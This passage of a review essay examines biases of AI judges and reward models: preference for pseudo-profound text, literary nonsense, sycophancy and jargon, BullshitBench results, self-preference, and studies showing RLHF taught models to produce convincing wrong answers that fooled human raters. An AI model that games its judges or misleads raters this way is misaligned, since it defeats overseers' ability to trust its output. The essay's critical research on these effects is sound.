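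The finding about concreteness isn't strong evidence that the model lacks a representation of depth either. The main axis of such a map reflects whatever varies most among the chosen sentences. A third of these sentences were about household objects and many of the others were about the soul, so concreteness was likely to dominate. The model could still represent depth as a smaller difference that the map lost, and the classifier's success with the full set of numbers suggests this may have happened.

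A better test would keep whole templates out of the training data and check whether the classifier still labeled their sentences as empty. It could also include Chopra's vaguest posts, which a person wrote, and real aphorisms rewritten in cosmic vocabulary. If the classifier sorted those correctly, style would be a much less likely explanation for its accuracy.

Thomas also asked the chat version of Llama-3 8B to rate the similarity of pairs of statements from 0 to 100, using 180 of the sentences. A map based on its 32,400 answers showed more overlap between profound and empty sentences than the original model's map did. Thomas suggests that training on human feedback may reward a model for treating abstract language as meaningful, but calls this speculative. The two maps aren't directly comparable, because the original model's map comes from internal numbers and the chat version's comes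 from written answers. The ratings also measure similarity rather than depth. An empty sentence about love and a wise one share a subject, so a model that rates them as similar hasn't necessarily missed the difference in quality.

### Nonsense as literature

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed that the model could write with "literary depth and rhythm" (Fortune, 2025). Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested the model's literary judgment that month, and by March 2026 he had also tested GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes his experiments.

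Heilig began with a plain text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched variations by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate the literary quality of each from 1 to 10. One of the most extreme versions includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated it highly, and they consistently preferred such nonsense even with reasoning turned on.

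This is a difference in ranking, unlike GPT-4's uniformly high ratings, so it would affect a comparison between two texts. It is less clear what the models got wrong. Heilig's starting text is three flat sentences, which a literature teacher might also mark low, and many admired poems are hard to paraphrase, as Cohen allowed. To show that the models can't distinguish rich writing from nonsense, an experimenter would need a third text with just as many striking images that also makes sense. If the models gave the sensible text a 9 and the eschaton a 7, they would be overrating ornament but could still tell the two texts apart. Giving both a 9 would be a much worse failure, because it would mean they couldn't.

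Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate it. The nonsense could raise or lower their evaluation. This is harder to excuse than his other finding, because readers can disagree about whether a strange image is good literature, but nonsense has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. Eriksson's meaningless equation also seems to have swayed readers in both directions. An effect that can go either way is still an error, but it is harder for a model or a dishonest author to exploit than a consistent one, since they would have to learn which nonsense helps with which judge.

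#### The origin of the preference

Heilig found GPT-5's own prose ornate and often incoherent. He thinks the model had been optimized to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people would find it coherent. He also argues that AI judges can pass such preferences from one generation of models to the next, and he found the same preference for nonsense in successive versions of GPT-5.

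The mechanism is plausible. If a developer rewards stories that an AI judge rates highly, and the judge gives high ratings to fluorescent hums and existential voids, the next model will write more of them. If that model then becomes a judge, it may rate them highly too. But persistence across versions is weak evidence for this mechanism, because the versions presumably share much of their training text and many of their methods, and could have the same preference without learning it from a judge. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one on an AI judge's preferences and the other on people's, and compare their prose and ratings. Heilig could not do this with access only to the finished models.

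Heilig also noticed that, after he published his August results, GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. The phrases, or discussions of them, may also have entered later training data. Either way, recognizing particular phrases doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging unfamiliar ones, so researchers need fresh sentences for each new model, as Herrera-Berg's group had realized.

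#### Whether people would do better

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved in the work, agreed that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he doubted that people are so different, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots.

He has a point about Heilig's experiments, because a claim that models are worse than people needs people's ratings of the same texts. Experiments in psychology also give little reason to assume that human readers would be immune to such nonsense. Herrera-Berg's results do count against him to some extent, since most of the models rated the same sentences higher than people did. But those people were rating profundity, so their ratings don't show that they would be unimpressed by a surveillance camera described in the language of Wagner.

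Even if people and models were equally biased on average, replacing many human raters with one AI judge would make the bias easier to exploit. Some readers love obscurity and others hate it, so a writer who uses it takes a risk with each new reader. A single model judges millions of answers with much the same bias, so a writer who learns what it rates highly can use that repeatedly. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

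### Questions that make no sense

BullshitBench tests what a model does when a user's question is nonsense. Its author, Peter Gostev, wrote the questions to use real terminology and look legitimate. An invented question of the same kind is "How many basis points of tensile strength does a corporate bond lose each quarter?" A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and tensile strength is a property of materials such as steel, so the question has no answer.

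The second version of the benchmark has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with 13 techniques. According to Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, three AI judges grade each answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer is green if it clearly identifies the question as incoherent and declines to go along with it, amber if it points out some problems but still engages with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. The headline score is the share of green answers.

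Scores have risen since late 2025, but very unevenly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Newer Claude models then pushed back on more than 70% of the questions, and later on more than 90%. The table gives Arena's figures for selected models from early 2026 and before.

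| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

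Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored far below Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that size alone doesn't produce this ability. The sudden improvement between Claude versions is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

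The project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The model clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the benchmark's older set of 55 general questions, it clearly pushed back on only 8 and accepted 27, about half. So how often a model appears to accept nonsense depends a good deal on the questions.

The result also depends on how the benchmark treats partial challenges. GPT-5.5 noticed some problem in 73 of the 100 questions, but its headline score was less than half that. Someone who asks a confused question may get more help from an answer that points out the confusion and then addresses what they probably meant. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis of 8,000 responses, argues that the benchmark mixes detecting nonsense with a style of responding to it, because it heavily rewards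 refusing outright to engage.

That objection is fair, but one of the statistics behind it is weaker evidence than it seems. The critique reports that a model's agreement with any of the top scorers correlates with its own score at more than .95. If agreement means getting the same grade on a question, a high correlation is nearly automatic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got green on about nine questions in ten, so another model can agree with it often only by getting green often. The correlation would be high whether the benchmark measured style, detection or anything else the top models do consistently.

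Another possible weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leads the ranking, is also one of the three graders. The final score averages all three graders' scores, which limits how much any one of them could raise the scores of its own developer's models. The graders agree on about 80% of outcomes. It is also easier to judge whether an answer challenged a question than to notice that the question is nonsense, so a grader may judge answers reliably even if it often fails to spot nonsense on its own.

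### Refusing a question and rating a sentence

A good BullshitBench score doesn't show that a model would give empty text a low rating, partly because the benchmark uses a different kind of nonsense. Anyone who knows some finance can explain what is wrong with the question about the bond, so that question is closer to Evans's fake physical laws than to a pseudo-profound sentence. A model could become excellent at catching misused terms and still rate vague text highly.

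The two tasks also put different pressures on a model. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model may answer a question even when it detects that the question is confused. Answering can therefore reflect compliance as much as poor detection. In a rating task, the model can give a 1 and still do what the user asked. High ratings for empty sentences are harder to explain by helpfulness, although the instruction to think about what each statement might mean encourages a charitable reading.

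BullshitBench also has only nonsense questions, much as the stings on journals had only bad papers. A model that challenged every question, including sensible ones about bonds, would therefore score 100%. Pairing each nonsense question with a sensible one would be fairly easy, and would show how much of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from models getting better at telling the two apart and how much from models objecting more to everything.

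An AI judge usually has to choose between two answers to a sensible question and prefer the useful one to the impressive one, which neither of these tasks tests. GPT-5.4 clearly rejected nearly half of the nonsense questions, but it was also among the models that rated Heilig's nonsense highly. Claude's much higher score is encouraging, but developers who want to use it as a judge would still have to test it on pairs of answers.

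### Whether reasoning helps

People who reason well tend to rate empty sentences lower, but results so far don't suggest that reasoning before answering helps models do the same. Herrera-Berg's prompts couldn't test this because they gave the models no room to reason. Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning first, but GPT-5 and its successors preferred Heilig's nonsense with reasoning on. In BullshitBench, Arena found that models that used more reasoning didn't reliably reject more questions, and that reasoning made the results worse in several model families.

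Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use a larger reasoning budget to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question deserves one. This is a conjecture, but it fits how developers commonly train these models, using mathematics and programming problems that have solutions. Such training does little to teach them that some problems should be abandoned.

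The same could happen with a pseudo-profound sentence. A model that writes a thousand words about what the sentence might mean will probably find a meaning, as Dalton did, and may then credit the sentence with the meaning it has just supplied. Pennycook's group thought that reflective people notice when they have done this. A researcher could check whether models do too by reading their reasoning on the sentences they rate highly and comparing the interpretations from several runs of the same model.

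## Experiments that change only how a text sounds or who signed it

The most direct way to test whether a style cue changes an AI judge's choices is to have the judge choose between two versions of an answer that differ only in that cue. Researchers have done this with jargon, vagueness, length, doubt and emotional tone. Others have kept the text the same and changed the name attached to it. These experiments include the matched comparison that most hoaxes lack, but it is hard to change how a text sounds without also changing what it says.

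### Pairs that differ in one cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one cue at a time. For example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" became a sentence that began "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had the model rewrite the ornate version back into a plain one, and compared the two rewrites. Any features the model adds to every rewrite should then appear in both versions.

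The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs.

For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with the stronger cue and 0 if it doesn't. A reward model prefers whichever version it scores higher. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people prefer the version with the stronger cue, and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

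skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The ideal skew rate is people's own rate rather than 50%, since a list, for example, can be more useful than a paragraph. But a judge could match that rate and still choose the ornate version in the wrong pairs. Suppose people prefer the jargon in 30 pairs out of 100 and a judge prefers it in 70. They must disagree on at least 40 pairs, would disagree on about 58 if their choices were unrelated, and could disagree on all 100. A judge that tossed a coin would have a miscalibration rate of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

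By that standard, the reward models did very badly on jargon and vagueness, with miscalibration rates above 50% for both. For lists the rate was only about 15%, because the models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and people usually chose it too. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

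Of the cues tested, vagueness is the closest to empty but impressive text. In the example given, a specific answer about visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes risk became "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The rewrite makes more claims but gives less information. Most of the questions for this cue came from researchers asking about technical work, where a vague reply has little value, so the results are the best evidence from these experiments that reward models can score answers with less substance higher.

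The other pairs separate style from content less well. The example of a lengthened answer adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, so a judge might have preferred it for the extra information. The human verdicts are also noisy because each pair had only three raters. A different three would sometimes have reached a different majority, which must account for some of the models' apparent errors.

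### From training labels to a reward model's taste

The researchers also measured how much more of a cue one answer had than the other, and correlated this difference with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Since people slightly preferred answers with less of the cues, the reward model's clear preference for more of them wasn't just an exaggeration of what people preferred on the same pairs.

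The model may have exaggerated the slight preferences for jargon and lists in its training data. People favored jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data, which would make sense if the technical answers in the training data had often won because they were better in other ways. Bharadwaj's group suggests that people may also have noticed the jargon more when the answers differed in little else.

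Retraining gives better evidence that the data matter. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, added the cue to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the reward models further to prefer the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. The models' scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

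But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored either cue more than people did, so training them against it was an overcorrection. The experiment also can't prove where the original preferences came from, since more training could presumably remove a preference whatever its origin. It does show that a fairly modest change to the training examples can change those preferences substantially.

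### Newer judges and the placement of a cue

These judges date from early 2025 or before, and AI judges have changed since. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave an existing set of bias tests to seven judges. Two were older, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five were from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent some prompts twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance, and counted only the changes beyond that number. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but no more than six for any of the 2026 judges.

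When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, padding an answer with relevant but redundant sentences helped it. All five 2026 judges penalized padding, enough that the better answer won meaningfully less often when it was padded. They reacted to emotional tone and invented citations at least as much as the older judges did. The researchers didn't test jargon or vagueness, where Bharadwaj's group found the worst failings, so it's unclear whether the 2026 judges share them.

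Earlier versions of these tests put the invented citation on the worse answer, which can hide a judge's dislike of citations by making the judge look accurate. Lukassen's group put it on each answer in turn. They also did this with eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. The typical model chose the better answer 66% of the time without the citation, 81% with the citation on the worse answer, and 41% with it on the better one. The citation changed many verdicts in both positions, but a test would have revealed the problem only with the citation on the better answer.

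These results don't fit the simple view that AI judges defer to authority. The judges' dislike of the citations may also be justified. One citation credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a young bird's development, and an answer that includes it deserves to lose some marks.

The tests of emotional tone have a similar difficulty. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. One angry answer, to a sum about the price of two cars, begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Plenty of people would prefer a calmer answer with the same total, and the researchers didn't collect human choices for these pairs. Bharadwaj's results for lists showed that a large effect on a judge isn't a fault if people react the same way.

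### Expressions of doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with people on a task where tone should be irrelevant. Its benchmark, EMBER, uses answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. The researchers added phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or of confidence, and asked AI judges whether each answer was correct. The judges were given the right answer, so they only had to check whether each answer matched it.

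Some AI judges still accepted far fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's barely changed. In a smaller test, nine people judged plain answers with 87.3% accuracy and answers that expressed doubt with 87.0% accuracy.

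Most of the judges rated plain statements highest, emphatically confident ones lower and doubtful ones lowest, so they seem to have penalized hedging more than they rewarded emphasis. Some of the emphatic versions are also odd English, such as the claim that five seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

Lee and colleagues then had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers alone. They tested people only on the marking task, not on these comparisons. It's harder to call the judge wrong here, because someone who asks how many milliseconds there are in five seconds may well find needless doubt annoying. But a model trained on such comparisons would be rewarded for leaving out doubts, including ones it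 ought to express.

All five judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to doubt. It is unclear whether current judges still penalize doubt.

### Judges that agree with one another

AI judges from different companies may give an answer the same mark because they share a weakness, so their agreement doesn't prove that the mark is right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested this with Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The three judges scored work by 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. They ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts, which training usually depends on, correlated at 0.72.

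One task was to write an investor pitch for an education company in China. The pitch forecast rapid growth in after-school tutoring, and the judges scored it above 9 out of 10, praising its professional tone and clear projections. None mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

The researchers then had each judge write down what an expert would know about the task, list the biases it might fall into, and set its own scoring criteria before giving a score. Claude gave the pitch 6.5 and pointed out the legal risk and sums that didn't add up. GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning the policy into a competitive advantage. The judges evidently could produce the relevant fact when made to look for it, so in this case their earlier agreement was based on how the pitch was presented.

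Across all the tasks, the new procedure lowered the correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the original agreement was shallow. But judges that draw up different criteria will disagree more even if they are all thoughtful. When the judges had to write their criteria under the same five headings, such as style and structure, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.70, not far from the original values. The researchers themselves stress that much of the agreement comes from sharing a marking scheme.

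They also had no human marks to compare with, so they can't say which procedure was more accurate. Agreement rose in education and academic writing, where experts share standards, and fell slightly in literature. Knowledge should have this effect, and the pattern makes pure noise a poor explanation for the overall fall in agreement. The pitch shows that shared heuristics can produce agreement, but it is still unclear how much of the agreement between AI judges comes from them.

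### Predictability as a machine's fluency

People tend to believe what they find easy to read. A language model doesn't squint at pale letters, but it does find some texts easier to predict than others. As it reads, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain at each step as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text is predictable for that model.

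Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that AI judges prefer their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them. They had models judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Most of the other models favored predictable answers more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written them. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities, which measure how unpredictable a text is to a model, from GPT-4, so they didn't test their explanation on it, even though it had the strongest preference for its own answers.

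Predictability plays a smaller role in later results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that answers from a judge's own family of models had a perplexity of about 2 to that judge, and other answers about 4. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the judges' measured preference for their own family. But predictable answers may also be better, and the researchers leave open whether predictability causes the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, so this difference accounts for at most 16% of the variation in preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when the comparison covered only highly predictable answers, judges still favored their own on programming tasks, but the preference nearly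 disappeared on health questions.

Judges may also prefer their own answers less than researchers first thought. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. The judges favored the substitute almost as often. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. This doesn't challenge Wataoka's other finding, that predictable answers score well whoever wrote them. But none of these studies changed a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

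Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, came closest to doing so. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant, and used the model from each stage to write short stories and to judge them. Training made the stories more predictable. When measured with a model from the other family, surprise per token was about 24% to 25% lower in stories by the trained Zephyr models than in stories by the raw one, and 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2.

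The researchers also asked the models which of two stories was better. By the best estimates, training raised no model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. These estimates are rough because there were only ten writing prompts, and an increase of about five points is possible for the pairs that differed most. Still, training that makes a model's own writing more predictable doesn't seem to give it a strong preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

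The researchers also tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality by raising the temperature, but some of the stories became incoherent. In one, a river appears on a map, hasn't existed for centuries, and has been erased. A judge that marks down unpredictable text may therefore be responding to real faults, which is also a reason to be careful with the correlations above.

Predictability does not easily explain why models rate pseudo-profound sentences highly. A website that combines words at random tends to produce surprising combinations, so if models favored predictable text, they should give lower ratings to sentences like "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Favoring predictable text would be more likely to raise their ratings of clichés and mission statements.

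### Scrambled stories and the word "creative"

Before trusting any verdicts, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the share of 60 pairs in which the judge chose the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three trained stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
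| Zephyr, raw model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, trained on example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, also trained on preferences | 40% | 98% |

When the question was about creativity, the trained OLMo-2 judges mostly chose whichever version came first. After its first stage of training, Zephyr instead chose the scrambled story 87% of the time, and these choices weren't close calls. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual," which would favor a story in random order.

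This is nearly the opposite of how people respond to empty sentences, which stop impressing them when the words are scrambled. The judge could detect the difference, since changing one word of the question corrected its answer. Larger judges may not make this mistake, but it supports the suspicion that some high ratings for empty sentences come from how a model interprets a word like "profound". None of the judges was good at detecting that a story was unrelated to the prompt, even when asked which story was better.

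### The name on the text

Changing an author's name leaves the text itself unchanged, which avoids the difficulties with rewriting. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 styles in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own versions, and asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better fitted the style. Some saw no names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

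| GPT-4's version chosen by | No names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names raised preference for GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Each of the 13 models shifted more than the human average. In a second study, models judged stories by 14 AI writers, and the effect was 25.8 points, so it wasn't limited to GPT-4's prose.

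The labels weren't quite comparable, since one named a celebrated author and his translator and the other said "AI-generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the models shifted by a similar amount. They didn't run this version with people, so some of the effect in people may come from respect for Queneau.

An author's name can be a fair reason to give a difficult text more credit, but not when the text can be checked against a rule. One of Queneau's styles avoids the letter "e". The translation follows this rule, while GPT-4's version uses the letter nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time with the correct names and 63.9% with the names swapped, and one of them praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often after the swap, falling from 38.7% to 18.2%. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 40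 choices, but the contrast is large. Language models are bad at noticing individual letters, so they may have relied on the name because they had nothing better to go on, much as people who knew little physics had to judge fake laws by their sound.

The models' explanations changed along with their choices. They praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the translator's Cockney version when the names were correct, but called the same spelling caricatured or nearly incomprehensible when the names were swapped. These explanations may be rationalizations, so they don't show how the name affected the choice.

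AI judges also give work a higher score when a label says it is their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate one another's selections. No model had written any of the text, so the judges had no personal style to recognize. Without labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. But labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The selection was the same under both labels, so predictability can't explain the difference.

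When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the effect on the overall score was smaller, about 0.2 points out of ten, and judges rated the proposals labeled as their own slightly less feasible. The direction of a label's effect therefore depends on what the judge rates. Labels are also easier to remove from a text than jargon is.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

A judge that cares mainly about quality can still end up selecting for style, if the answers it chooses from are about equally good. Suppose that a judge scores answers by the rule

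score = quality + 0.5 × style

and that quality and style vary independently among a model's answers, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is about 1.12. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores and, on average, the same share of the winner's lead, about 2.2 points. The other 0.56 points come from style, and because the rule halves style, the winner's style is about 1.1 above average.

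If the answers differ much less in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the scores is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and quality accounts for only 14% of it.

| Standard deviation of quality | Winner's gain in quality | Gain if the judge ignored style | Winner's gain in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Both rows use the same judge and the same rule. In the first, the judge's bias toward style removes about a tenth of the quality that selection could have gained, and in the second it removes nearly two thirds. The arithmetic is the same if the judge is a person. The second row is probably closer to a strong model answering an easy question, since most of its answers will be good. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring answers more common, though it does this over many rounds rather than by keeping the best of 100 answers.

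Style and quality may also be correlated. For instance, making an answer vaguer usually removes information. If the correlation were −0.6 in the second case, the winning answer would be about 0.12 points worse than average, so the developer would do better to pick one at random.

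## Experiments on people who rate AI output

Reward models learn from people's choices, so a weakness in human raters can affect a model even when machines do most of the judging. Researchers have looked for such weaknesses by asking people to judge AI answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people misjudged a model's answers more often after the researchers had trained it to win approval. Critics have since found serious flaws in that training.

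### Three routes to undeserved approval

If raters sometimes accept a wrong answer because it sounds right, RLHF will make such answers more common, much as picking the highest-rated of 100 answers selects for style as well as quality. If this happens, raters should make more mistakes about the model's answers after training than before.

A model could also deliberately tailor its answers to whoever will rate them. If so, the answers should change when the rater changes or when the model has evidence that nobody is rating them.

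Alternatively, fluent text may be persuasive in itself. People who explain a subject smoothly usually know something about it, and readers may give a language model the same credit. If so, raters would approve too many wrong answers even from a model that was never trained on human approval.

A real model may benefit in all three ways at once, but the remedies differ. For example, better reward data should reduce what training selects for, but it wouldn't stop people from associating fluency with knowledge.

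### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of the training route in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently of their raters. In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

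The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about passages like these, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

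The researchers then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. These were the people left after the researchers dropped recruits who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on tests they wrote themselves. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

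| Task and reward | Rater error before RLHF | Rater error after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so the raters on the reading task started out little better than chance and in one case ended up worse.

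The raters might just have become more generous, approving more answers of every kind. The changes in approval and error allow a rough check. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, H the share of correct answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval A = pH + (1 − p)F

error E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

If p stays the same, subtracting and adding these equations gives

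change in H = (change in A − change in E) / 2p

change in F = (change in A + change in E) / 2(1 − p)

About half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were correct. Based on those rates, with the first reading reward, approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 percentage points and approval of correct answers fell by about 10. With the second, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones. For programming, approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while approval of correct answers stayed level. If the raters had only become more lenient, they would have approved more of both, so they mostly became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

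After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, though the support was often selective or invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass raters' simple tests. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the rise in raters' errors. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's. A few gullible people don't explain the rise either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward.

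Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model that was rewarded only for correct answers, and tested it on 160 of the questions. Its accuracy improved, and approval of its wrong answers rose much less than it had with the other rewards. On the reading task, people often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the other models to make convincing mistakes. Rewarding only correct answers isn't much of a remedy, though, because developers rely on raters mainly when they have no answer key.

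Nobody instructed these models to mislead anyone. The researchers also tried to find the models' flawed programs with a detector that reads a model's internal numbers. It did little better than guessing, although a similar detector had been nearly perfect at finding flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model. Training may have changed the programs without producing anything like a plan to deceive, which would explain the result, but a detector can fail for many other reasons.

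### Flaws in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and re-ran part of its experiment. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the original training was too unrealistic to show how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

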